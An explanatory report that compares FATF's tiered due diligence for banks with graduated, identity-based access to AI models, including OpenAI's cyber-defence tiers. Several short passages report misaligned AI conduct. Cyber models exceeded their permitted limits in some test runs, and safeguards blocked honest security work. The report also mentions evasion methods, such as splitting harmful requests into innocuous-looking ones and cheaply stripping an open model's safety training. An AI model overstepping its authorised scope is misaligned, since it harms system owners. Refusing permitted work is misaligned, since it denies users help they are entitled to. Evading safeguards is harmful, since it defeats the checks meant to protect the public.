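# The FATF risk-based approach and tiered due diligence as a model for graduated access to AI

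## What are FATF due diligence and graduated AI access?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Under those standards, a bank checks some customers lightly, most in the ordinary way and a few closely, depending on the risk each presents. Companies that provide artificial intelligence (AI) models have begun to treat their customers similarly. An anonymous member of the public gets one set of capabilities, while a laboratory or security firm that has proved its identity may get a wider set. "Graduated access" means giving users different models, or different protections on the same model, depending on what the provider knows about them.

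FATF's rules do not bind AI providers as such, but several proposals for checking AI users borrow openly from finance, which has decades of experience with similar checks and with people evading them.

### Money laundering and FATF

Money laundering is the processing of criminal proceeds to disguise where they came from. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) gives the example of a drug trafficker who buys a restaurant and mixes drug money with its legitimate earnings, so that all of it looks like income from meals. The restaurant eventually has to deposit the money, and its bank is well placed to notice something wrong. The law therefore requires banks to find out who their customers are and what they do. Bankers call this duty "know your customer" (KYC). FATF calls it customer due diligence, which means identifying and verifying a customer and its owners, understanding the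 purpose of the relationship, and monitoring it over time.

The Group of Seven founded FATF in 1989. Its members include 38 countries and territories (it suspended Russia in February 2023), and nine regional bodies extend its standards to much of the rest of the world. FATF adopted the current version of its 40 Recommendations in February 2012 and has amended them many times since, most recently in June 2026 (FATF, 2012). Interpretive notes to many of the Recommendations explain how countries should apply them.

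The Recommendations, which are not a treaty, bind a bank when its country writes them into law. In the United States, the duties are mainly in the Bank Secrecy Act, which predates FATF and which Congress extended through the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Outside assessors then examine each country in a mutual evaluation, checking whether its rules match the Recommendations and whether they work. FATF (2026), which reports the adoption of evaluations of Austria, Italy and Singapore, describes its newer assessments as placing greater emphasis on results.

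FATF may place a country that does badly on one of two public lists. The "grey list" names jurisdictions under increased monitoring. The "black list" names high-risk jurisdictions, for which FATF calls on other countries to apply closer checks and, in the worst cases, countermeasures. Listing hurts a country because foreign banks begin to question anyone connected with it more closely.

### From uniform rules to a risk-based approach

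FATF's first Recommendations, issued in 1990, called for institutions to identify all customers in much the same way. A 2003 revision let institutions adjust the extent of some checks to the risk. The 2012 revision required this and put the requirement first, as Recommendation 1. Its older wording, which survives in *Recommendation 1* from CFATF, FATF's Caribbean counterpart, directed countries to assess their risks and ensure that preventive measures were "commensurate with the risks identified". The stated reason was efficiency, because an institution that spends the same effort on every customer has less left for the high-risk ones.

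Under that wording, countries had to require stronger measures where risk was higher, but the rule for lower risk was only that they "may decide to allow" lighter ones. A bank that feared a fine had little reason to apply lighter measures to any customer. With some 1.4 billion people still lacking a bank account, FATF (2025) changed the rule so that countries must allow and encourage simplified measures where risk is lower. It also replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate", which it defines as corresponding appropriately to the identified risk and effectively mitigating it.

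FATF's guidance on national risk assessments treats risk as a function of threat (the person or group that might do harm), vulnerability (whatever they could exploit) and consequence (the damage if they succeed). For the restaurant's bank, the threat is a drug gang with cash to hide. The vulnerability is an account that accepts large cash deposits while nobody compares the takings with the number of tables. The consequence is that the gang gets clean money and uses it to buy more drugs. A schoolteacher who receives one salary payment a month may bank at the same branch, but her account offers the gang very little, so the bank can reasonably look hard at the restaurant and only briefly at the teacher.

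The standards apply this reasoning through three levels of checks. Simplified due diligence means reduced checks, which a bank may use where an assessment has shown lower risk. Standard due diligence is the full set of checks, used when the bank has found neither lower nor higher risk in a customer. Enhanced due diligence adds checks where the risk is higher.

A bank must also identify the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, or on whose behalf someone makes a transaction. If the trafficker registers the restaurant to a company, and the company to a cousin, the trafficker is still the beneficial owner.

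### How people reach an AI model

A large AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it controls. People use the model through a website or app, or connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API), and every request reaches the provider's systems. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it.

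This difference determines whether a provider can grade access. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the host of a model can monitor usage, limit its rate, revoke accounts, update protections, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model after release. The developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. The copy's protections may not last long either. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. A developer can still ask for identification before a download, but it cannot reassess the user afterwards.

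The protections, usually called safeguards, come in two main forms. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and they add separate programs called classifiers, which check the user's request or the model's draft answer and block what they flag as dangerous. Both rely mainly on the text, which is often not enough to judge a request. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system both need the answer, and they may type identical words. A safeguard that relies only on the text must answer both or refuse both. An attacker can exploit this by splitting a plainly harmful request into a series of ordinary-looking ones. Users can say who they are in the conversation, but they can also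 lie.

### Who proposed customer checks for AI

The first detailed proposals applied to computing power ("compute") rather than to models. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called in 2023 for AI companies to adopt something like KYC, and Egan and Heim (2023) developed the idea for cloud companies that rent out compute in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Training one of the most capable models takes so much compute that most developers rent it. The cloud company bills by the hour for each chip, so it can estimate the total number of calculations a customer has bought without reading the customer's data. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government set a threshold for that total, initially around the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. For customers approaching the threshold, the cloud company would verify the business and its beneficial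 owners, ask what the compute was for, watch for changes in use and report high-risk cases to the government. The warning signs they suggested include unclear funding and being based in a country on FATF's black list.

They also expected people to cheat, because bank customers had. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their deposits to stay under the limit (known as structuring). A developer could likewise divide a large training project into pieces below the threshold, or spread it over several cloud companies.

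A later proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), goes further by having cloud providers log all access against verified identities and refuse compute above the regulatory threshold to anyone unverified. It presents this as a natural extension of KYC's success in finance. Egan and Heim are more cautious about that success. They report that compliance with the American reporting rules stayed low until regulators began to impose real penalties in 1985, and they cite an estimate that financial-crime compliance cost $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022.

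Checks on compute cover the few organisations that train very large models, but not the much larger number of people who use finished ones. Egan and Heim explicitly excluded the use of models after training from their discussion. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, treats AI companies' checks on their users as a separate application of due diligence. In an undated explainer, it says that no such scheme exists, but this is no longer true.

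Proposals from 2025 and 2026 take up this second application. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, comes closest to the banking model. It describes how banks verify identity, check lists of suspected terrorists and apply enhanced due diligence to higher-risk customers, such as obtaining a full list of beneficial owners. It suggests that AI developers could vet anyone who wants a model with dual-use capabilities, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, in much the same way. Applicants would state their intended use, and the developer would check their identity and past queries, then monitor whether they used the model as stated. The developer could offer approved users a separate version of the model, or offer everyone the same version and check permission only when someone tries to use the dual-use capabilities.

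Wybitul would base the checks on the content of the answer. In his example from biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, laboratory protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require proof of identity, and the question about surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. He puts the cost of an identity check at under $2 per user. He estimates that even a clumsy system that demanded verification for every query about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

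Wybitul argues that if a provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, honest users can only gain. This is hard to dispute, but safety stays the same only if verification keeps out nearly all of the people the refusal kept out. Wybitul assumes that providers can make verification strict enough, but nobody has tested his framework. An identity document also establishes only who is asking, not why they are asking.

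Work on biological risk has since moved in the same direction. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that measures which biological requests a model refuses, recommends limiting some hazardous material to verified scientific users under institutional oversight. It adds that nobody has yet systematically deployed such verification for AI biosecurity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls access control the most consequential layer of protection for biological AI because it determines whether a developer can enforce the other layers. Practice is further along in cybersecurity, where OpenAI runs an identity-based programme for defenders. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) places this programme between a closed model and a public one.

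These schemes mostly leave the provider in charge. Toh and Jain would instead have regulators or an independent standards body define the tiers, classifying AI systems first and then users. Anonymous users could access learning systems of limited capability and download their weights. For more capable research and development systems, users would have to register and identify themselves as the systems' capability rose. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, through a hosted service that records their use.

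In Toh and Jain's scheme, a system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. If these indicate different tiers, the highest one applies. FATF uses a looser method, asking banks to consider all the relevant factors before deciding on an overall level of risk, so a reassuring fact about a customer can offset a worrying one. Toh and Jain's rule is easier to audit and leaves less room for wishful thinking, but it could put a harmless system in a strict tier because of a single feature.

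### Why the comparison matters in law

FATF can extend its standards to new activities. In October 2018 it amended them to cover virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies, and under the note to Recommendation 1, countries should consider covering any other type of business that criminals might abuse for money laundering or terrorist financing. Using a model to design a pathogen is neither of these, so these provisions do not provide a basis for general rules on access to AI.

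The comparison with banks can still matter in a negligence case, where the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care and may hear evidence of what careful businesses do. Common practice in the defendant's own trade does not settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case of 1932, two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable anyway, because a whole trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, an AI provider might be liable even if its competitors check their customers just as little. A claimant might point to banks as proof that a business can verify customers and their owners at scale. The provider might reply that a bank handles a different product, under a statute that specifies what it must check. A judge or jury would weigh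 both points and treat bank practice as one piece of evidence about reasonable care, not as a binding rule.

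## When does FATF require simplified, standard or enhanced due diligence?

FATF's *Recommendation 10* and its interpretive note set out the rules on checking customers. They begin by banning anonymous accounts and accounts in obviously fictitious names, so a bank needs a name even from its lowest-risk customer. Toh and Jain's lowest tier for AI does not require a name.

### What triggers the checks

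A bank must carry out due diligence when it starts a business relationship, for instance by opening an account. It must also do so for occasional transactions (those for people with no continuing relationship with the bank) above $15,000 or €15,000. Wire transfers have separate rules and a lower limit. Payments that appear linked count as one transaction, so exchanging $8,000 in the morning and another $8,000 in the afternoon should still trigger the checks.

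A bank must also carry out due diligence, whatever the amount, if it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, or if it doubts that the identification data it already holds is true or adequate.

A bank can rely on what it has already established about a customer unless it doubts that information, so it need not identify the customer again at every payment. A material change in how the customer uses the account might raise such doubt, for example if a dormant savings account suddenly handles daily transfers. For customers who predate the rules, the bank reviews its records according to importance and risk.

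### The four measures

Once something triggers the duty, the bank must do four things:

- identify the customer, and verify the identity from reliable, independent documents, data or information;
- identify the beneficial owner and take reasonable steps to verify who that is, which for a company includes understanding its ownership and control structure;
- understand the purpose and intended nature of the relationship;
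- monitor the relationship, checking that transactions fit what the bank knows about the customer's business, risk and, where necessary, source of funds.

If an employee opens an account for a company, the bank must also identify the employee and verify that the company authorised them.

The bank applies all four measures to every customer, including low-risk ones, but the risk determines how extensively it applies each one. It can also mix the levels, for instance by admitting a customer on normal checks and then monitoring the account closely, or the reverse. FATF warns that a customer who poses little risk at identification may still need ordinary monitoring. For example, a charity with well-known local trustees is easy to identify but may send money into a war zone.

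### Which facts raise or lower the risk

The interpretive note gives examples of facts that may point to higher or lower risk:

| | Potentially higher risk | Potentially lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Non-residents; unexplained distance between customer and bank; cash-intensive businesses; companies that exist to hold personal assets; nominee shareholders or bearer shares; unusually complex ownership | Financial institutions under effective supervision; listed companies that must disclose their owners; public administrations and enterprises |
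| Country | Inadequate controls on money laundering; sanctions or embargoes; significant corruption or other crime; support for terrorism | Effective controls on money laundering; little corruption or other crime |
| Product or transaction | Private banking; anonymous transactions, including cash; payments from unknown or unconnected people | Life insurance with an annual premium under $1,000; pension schemes funded from wages that members cannot sign over; limited accounts meant to widen access to banking |
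| Delivery channel | Remote business, if the bank has done nothing to reduce its risk | No example |

(A nominee shareholder holds shares on someone else's behalf. Bearer shares belong to whoever has the certificate.)

The examples are guidance, and a bank may find some of them irrelevant to a particular customer. The bank must also consider the purpose of the account, the amounts involved, and how long and how regularly it has dealt with the customer. Many banks combine such factors into a numerical score.

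Most of FATF's lower-risk examples fall into two groups. In some, another body already monitors the customer, as a stock exchange monitors a listed company. In others, the product is hard to misuse. For example, it is hard to launder money through a pension that nobody can sell or borrow against. FATF gives no example of a private individual who is lower risk because of who they are, and individuals usually qualify because the product is limited. An AI provider could apply the same reasoning by giving a less capable model to people it knows little about.

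Until February 2025, FATF listed any business conducted without a face-to-face meeting as an example of potentially higher risk. It now lists remote business only where the bank has not taken appropriate measures to reduce the risk. FATF explains that remote business has become standard practice in many countries and that digital identity systems may make it safer. The change makes the model easier to apply to AI companies, because they meet almost all their customers online and the old example would have covered all of those customers.

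### What each level adds or relaxes

Standard due diligence means applying the four measures in full. For simplified due diligence, FATF suggests that a bank could verify identity after the relationship has begun, for example once transactions pass a set amount. The bank could also update its identification records less often and scrutinise transactions less, based on a reasonable monetary threshold. It could infer the purpose of an account from its type, such as a wage account, instead of asking.

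Simplified due diligence measures have to match the reason for the lower risk. If a product is lower risk because it cannot hold much money, the bank may delay verifying the customer's identity, but it must still monitor the account closely enough to know that the customer has stayed within the limit.

Enhanced due diligence must include closer monitoring. A bank can review the account more often, apply more controls, and select patterns of transactions for examination. Beyond that, FATF offers a menu:

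- more information about the customer, such as occupation and assets, with more frequent updates;
- more information about the purpose of the relationship and the reasons for particular transactions;
- the source of the customer's funds or wealth;
- approval from senior management to begin or continue the relationship;
- a first payment from an account in the customer's own name at a bank with similar standards.

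These measures serve different purposes. Requiring the first payment to come from the customer's account at another bank lets the institution rely on that bank's identification of the same person. Asking about the source of wealth helps to expose a customer with a genuine identity but illicit money, which more copies of a passport would not do. Senior approval takes the decision away from the employee who may earn a bonus for bringing in the customer, though it adds no new information.

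Only a country can go further than simplified due diligence, by exempting a type of institution or activity from some of the Recommendations. It may do so only in strictly limited circumstances and where the risk is low.

### Rules that override the bank's judgement

A bank may never use simplified measures where it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, however safe the customer looks. If it becomes suspicious, it should normally identify the customer and the beneficial owner and verify their identities, even if an exemption or threshold would otherwise apply.

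Recommendation 12 covers politically exposed persons (PEPs), who hold or have held prominent public functions, such as heads of state, senior politicians, generals and senior judges. A bank must have a way of finding out whether a customer or beneficial owner is a foreign PEP. If so, senior management must approve the relationship, and the bank must monitor it more closely and take reasonable measures to establish the source of wealth and funds. For domestic PEPs and those in international organisations, these extra measures apply only where the business relationship is higher risk. The same rules apply to PEPs' family members and close associates.

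Officials face enhanced checks because someone who awards public contracts can take bribes and would need a bank to handle the money. A fixed rule also helps because ministers can be lucrative and well-connected customers, and a bank might otherwise find reasons to rate them as ordinary. The drawback is that honest officials and their children also have to explain where their money comes from.

Under Recommendation 19, banks must apply enhanced due diligence to people and companies from countries for which FATF calls for it. FATF lists countries for weaknesses in their systems, regardless of what a particular customer has done. Recommendation 13 also requires extra checks for cross-border correspondent banking, in which one bank provides accounts and payments to another bank whose customers it does not know directly.

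Targeted financial sanctions, which freeze the assets of named people and organisations, leave no discretion. FATF requires countries to fully implement the sanctions against financing weapons of mass destruction, whatever the level of risk, so a bank cannot exempt a listed person because it considers them harmless.

FATF's note to Recommendation 1, in the older text that CFATF reproduces, describes discretion as more appropriate in sectors with greater capacity and experience in this work. AI companies have little of that experience, so a regulator that copied FATF's reasoning might start them on more fixed rules than banks have and loosen the rules later.

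### When a bank cannot complete the checks

A bank should verify a customer's identity before or while setting up the relationship. Countries may let the bank finish verification later, as soon as reasonably practicable, if it manages the risk effectively and if waiting for verification would interrupt normal business. A stockbroker, for instance, may have to execute an order before the price moves. Until verification is complete, the institution needs safeguards, such as limits on the number, type or size of transactions.

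If the bank cannot complete the required measures, it must refuse to open the account or carry out the transaction, and must end any existing relationship with the customer. It must also consider making a suspicious transaction report, which goes confidentially to the state's financial intelligence unit.

A customer who is asked more questions may guess that the bank is suspicious and move the money. The law also forbids bank staff to disclose that they have reported a suspicion. FATF therefore lets a suspicious bank skip the checks if it reasonably believes they would alert the customer, as long as it files a report.

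An institution can refuse a customer without evidence of wrongdoing, so it may turn away an honest refugee who has lost her papers as well as a launderer who will not show his. FATF's 2025 revision tries to help people like the refugee.

### The 2025 changes

The revised Recommendation 1 replaces "commensurate" with "proportionate" and requires countries to encourage simplified measures as well as allow them. According to FATF's late 2024 draft, *Public Consultation on AML/CFT and Financial Inclusion*, countries could encourage them by issuing guidance on when lighter checks are appropriate and what they may involve, or through outreach to the industry. This duty is modest because a government can meet it without changing what any bank does.

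Two less prominent changes may matter more. Banks could already adjust different checks separately, but now they must consider doing so. Supervisors, the authorities that oversee banks, must now look at both a bank's risks and what it has done to reduce them. According to FATF, supervisors that look only at the risks can push banks into overcompliance. For example, a bank that serves many migrants may look risky to a supervisor that doesn't know the bank caps their transfers.

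FATF followed this in June 2025 with guidance on financial inclusion, meaning access to and use of formal financial services. FATF's president at the time, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, argued that exclusion is unjust and also hurts enforcement by feeding the informal markets where criminals hide. She said most excluded people lack documents or cannot afford the service, and are not higher risk.

In one example from the guidance, Swedish banks can confirm an asylum seeker's identity online with the country's migration agency, so the applicant does not need a passport. In another, banks in Singapore offer limited accounts to higher-risk customers, such as people with past convictions for serious financial crime. FATF reports that these accounts meet basic needs under enhanced monitoring, and that the banks must have a clear process for reviewing rejections and closures. Singapore's approach is especially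 relevant to graduated access because it separates how closely a provider monitors someone from how much it lets them do. An AI company could keep a customer it distrusts on a weak model under close supervision instead of banning them.

In *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized*, CGAP, a partnership that promotes financial services for poor people, welcomes most of the guidance. It highlights the advice that when two measures would both control the risk, the less burdensome one is usually better. It also notes that FATF now defines inclusion as both access to suitable services and active use of them. By that definition, a basic account may count as a failure if its limits are too tight to meet anyone's everyday needs.

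CGAP is less satisfied with FATF's rules on international transfers, which FATF revised at the same meeting. The rules allow lighter identification for payments up to $1,000 or €1,000, but large banks do not use the exemption across borders because countries have applied it differently. The wider reform may also go unused in some banks. FATF can require a country to permit lighter checks, but a bank may keep using one strict process if it finds that cheaper.

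### How the EU and the United States put the levels into law

The European Union has set specific figures for many of these requirements. Regulation 2024/1624 will apply directly in every member state from 10 July 2027. It sets the general threshold for occasional transactions at €10,000, below FATF's figure, and requires identification for occasional cash transactions of €3,000 or more. Under simplified due diligence, a bank may delay verification by up to 60 days. It must update its information on higher-risk customers at least once a year and on everyone else at least every five years.

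The EU regulation is stricter than FATF on politicians, requiring enhanced measures for both domestic and foreign politically exposed persons. It supports simplified checks less strongly, providing only that firms "may" use them. The EU adopted the regulation in 2024, before FATF's revision.

American law has no general tier called "simplified due diligence". A bank must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number from any individual who opens an account, and verify their identity within a reasonable time. Under a rule that took effect in May 2018, it must also identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a company that becomes a customer, plus one person who controls the company. The same rule requires the bank to understand the relationship well enough to build a risk profile, and the bank decides how much more to check. For people without an account, the duties depend on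 the transaction, with separate rules for transfers of $3,000 or more and cash transactions above $10,000.

The fixed American rule on foreign officials requires enhanced scrutiny only of private banking accounts with a minimum deposit of $1 million that belong to, or benefit, a senior foreign political figure. In 2020, US regulators confirmed that banks have no general duty to take extra steps specifically for PEPs. The EU's numbers are easier for a bank to follow and for a supervisor to check. The American approach adapts better to unusual customers, but a bank may not learn what was expected until an examiner disagrees with its choice.

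### Three customers

Suppose a bank receives three applications. The first is from a low-income cleaner who wants an account to receive her wages. The bank offers her a basic account with a small maximum balance and no foreign transfers. Under FATF's examples, these limits, rather than her low income, can make her lower risk if a risk assessment supports that conclusion.

The bank takes her name and basic details. If national law allows, it can wait to verify her identity until her transactions pass a set amount, and then accept something other than a passport, provided the source is reliable and independent. It checks that she is opening the account for herself, since a launderer could pay her to open it for him. It infers the account's purpose from her wages and sets an alert for activity that does not fit. If money from strangers begins to arrive and leave in cash the same day, the bank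 will probably become suspicious. Once it does, simplified due diligence no longer applies, even if every payment was below the limit.

The second applicant is a company that imports floor tiles and is owned equally by two sisters. Nothing about it suggests unusually low or high risk, so the bank applies standard due diligence. It confirms from an official register that the company exists, identifies the person opening the account, and verifies both sisters as beneficial owners. It also asks what the company does, where its suppliers are and roughly how much it expects to pay them. The bank can then compare later transactions with these answers. Regular payments to a tile factory in Spain would fit, while a large payment to a jewellery dealer would need an explanation.

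The third applicant is an identical company, except that the sisters have sold 30% of it to a serving minister in another country's government. The bank does everything it did for the second company, and must also obtain senior approval, ask how the minister became wealthy and where the money for his shares came from, and monitor the account more closely. It might compare his salary with the price of the shares, and look for payments from businesses that hold contracts with his ministry. The added risk is that someone could use the company to bribe the minister, disguising the payment as a sale or a dividend. If he refuses to explain his wealth and the bank cannot establish its source another way, the bank should turn the company down.

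If the minister held only 10%, he would fall below the 25% threshold that EU and American law generally use to identify owners. The bank might then not have to treat him as a beneficial owner unless he controlled the company by some other means, and his stake might not trigger Recommendation 12. If the bank learned that he was a shareholder, it could still decide to apply enhanced checks for that reason.

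## How do AI providers grade access to their stronger models?

AI providers have no equivalent of Recommendation 10, so each company decides what to ask customers and what access to grant based on their answers. OpenAI uses one set of checks to verify that an organisation or person is real, and another to decide who may use its models for sensitive security work.

### Organisation verification at OpenAI

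In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would ask users for government-issued identity documents, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes two separate checks, a business check and an identity check. OpenAI may require either or both before a customer can use certain models, features or programmes. An advertiser, for instance, needs only the business check.

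For the business check, an organisation gives its legal name exactly as official records show it, its address, and details of its activities or intended use of OpenAI. It may also have to supply a tax or registration number, official documents, and proof that the person applying is authorised to do so. OpenAI may compare this information with business registers or tax records and screen the organisation for risk. A bank would ask the tile importer for similar information. The main difference is that a bank would also have to identify the owners. OpenAI's list of what to prepare doesn't mention owners, though its risk screening may cover them.

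OpenAI's identity check requires an original, physical government document from a supported country or territory, a camera, and sometimes a selfie to compare with the photo on the document. OpenAI accepts passports, driving licences, residence permits and employment authorisation cards. It rejects photocopies, mobile driving licences and digital identity cards, although FATF now thinks digital identity systems may make doing business remotely safer. The asylum seeker in Sweden whose bank can confirm her identity with the migration agency would need a physical document to pass OpenAI's check.

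Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block access after further attempts. The limit makes it harder for an accomplice to verify dozens of other people's accounts with the same passport.

Nobody at OpenAI can manually override a result, and the company won't give further details of a particular decision. An applicant can retry or appeal only if the notice or the product offers that option. The lack of a manual override prevents a persuasive customer from talking an employee into an exception, but it also leaves an honest applicant with unusual documents nobody to explain them to. Under FATF's approach, decisions about difficult customers go to senior management instead.

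An applicant who fails keeps whatever access they already had. An applicant who passes may still need separate approval for a particular model or programme. These approvals are most elaborate in cybersecurity.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, together with a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the need for trusted access with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", where vulnerabilities are software flaws that an attacker could use. As with Wybitul's question about viruses, the wording doesn't show whether the person wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

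The model's safeguards also obstructed honest security work, so the programme relaxed some of them for people who verified their identity. Teams that needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only scheme. Approved users still could not use the model to steal data, create malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests on systems.

By April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added tiers, and users at the top received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that strong KYC, a term from banking, and other objective criteria should guide access so that the company doesn't decide arbitrarily who gets it.

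In the same announcement, OpenAI argues that risk depends partly on who the user is and on how much of the use it can see. It therefore warns of limits on the permissive models for customers with Zero Data Retention, which means OpenAI does not store their requests, and for those who connect through another company's platform. Similarly, a bank can't check transactions it never sees against a customer's profile.

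OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out the three levels the programme had in May. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model with classifiers that blocked less of their work, such as analysing malware or confirming that a repair had fixed a flaw. The safeguards still blocked credential theft and attacks on other people's systems.

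The third level was a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. It was meant for specialised work such as penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. OpenAI had mainly trained this model to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so users who passed the stricter checks mostly gained fewer refusals.

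### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In August OpenAI replaced these levels with two tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. This tier provides general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for tasks such as penetration testing and developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability). By early September thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, including security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

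According to OpenAI's current programme overview, an individual applicant must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, turn on stricter account security, register a physical security key and pass an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that the company Persona carries out the identity check, which includes KYC checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

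An organisation may have to describe its security capabilities, the defensive work it plans and the OpenAI workspace it will use. Neither kind of applicant is guaranteed approval, even with a commercial contract.

OpenAI weighs identity, risk and intended use, as a bank would. It also considers the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, whereas banks don't ask customers how they will benefit the financial system. The criterion makes sense if OpenAI wants scarce access to go where it does the most good, but two equally honest applicants could get different answers because one looks more useful. That is hard to reconcile with April's promise of objective criteria.

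Biometric Update explains that the identity check connects a real person to the account, while the security key protects the account at later logins. The key holds a cryptographic credential on a physical device, so an attacker can't get in with a stolen password alone. OpenAI announced the key requirement for 1 September 2026, and its overview now gives existing individual users until 1 October to comply. Anyone who doesn't comply goes back to standard access. The key can't stop a verified user from misusing the account or giving it and the key to someone else.

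Approval covers internal work on systems that the customer owns or has permission to test. Customers can't resell or share their access, although approved partners can use the models in services for their own clients. The reduced safeguards are off by default. An administrator enables them for chosen employees or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user switches them on for each request, so a team can keep the usual safeguards for its other work.

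### How the strongest models changed the tiers

On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to rate dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and devise ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

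OpenAI responded by reserving the relaxed version of Astra for Red. A Blue customer can use Astra, but only with the safeguards that apply to the public. OpenAI says it is working on extending the relaxed version to Blue, but for now later models follow the same pattern:

| Models | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
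| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access for all Red organisations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access after separate approval |

A Blue customer's approval thus covered OpenAI's best general model in August but not in September, even if the customer had done nothing wrong. In finance, a customer usually moves between levels because of new facts about the customer, their country or how they use the account.

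OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk than from other members of the public. In effect, this is an additional tier below the default, and OpenAI places users in it without their applying.

OpenAI now has another step above Red's ordinary level. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published in November, introduces a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. OpenAI rates the model Critical, one level above its rating for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and released it first to selected Red customers. Under the conditions described in International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams After Model Finds 588*, OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the customer has permission to do, limits requests that could severely harm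 essential services, and by default accepts automated requests only from approved networks.

Some of these conditions guard against the model's behavior as much as the customer's. In OpenAI's tests without added safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber exceeded its permitted limits in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, and vetting the customer would not have prevented any of these breaches.

Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to the public, and both also reach Critical. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* argues that OpenAI was selling the public capabilities comparable to those it had just restricted, so banks must now assume that attackers have the same tools as defenders.

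This overstates what an ordinary customer can get. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026), OpenAI tightened the default limits on both models and admits that they are now less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. But PYMNTS has a point about the underlying skill. In an internal OpenAI test, GPT-6.2 Astra used recently disclosed browser flaws to take control in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

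Infobae also reports that in early tests both new models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to bypass their rules, and that OpenAI then adjusted their refusals. If those refusals fail, an attacker gets much of what Red customers get, without applying.

OpenAI has kept adding models at the top of its range. ETV Bharat's *సైబర్ భద్రతకు OpenAI కొత్త అస్త్రం* (2026) reports that in December the company announced GPT-6.2 Cyber, with early access for eligible customers.

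### How often each tier complies with requests

In August, OpenAI published results from its own internal test of how much the access tiers change what its models do. The test measured how often each model carried out advanced security requests, including ones about bypassing logins and combining several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. Of the two specialised models, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%.

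The first two figures are almost the same because the safeguards are layered. Blue removes the separate system that screens security requests, but the model itself still refuses because of its training. Red provides a model with different training. The test probably understates Blue's usefulness, because OpenAI chose advanced requests for it and recommends Blue for more routine work, such as reviewing code and responding to incidents.

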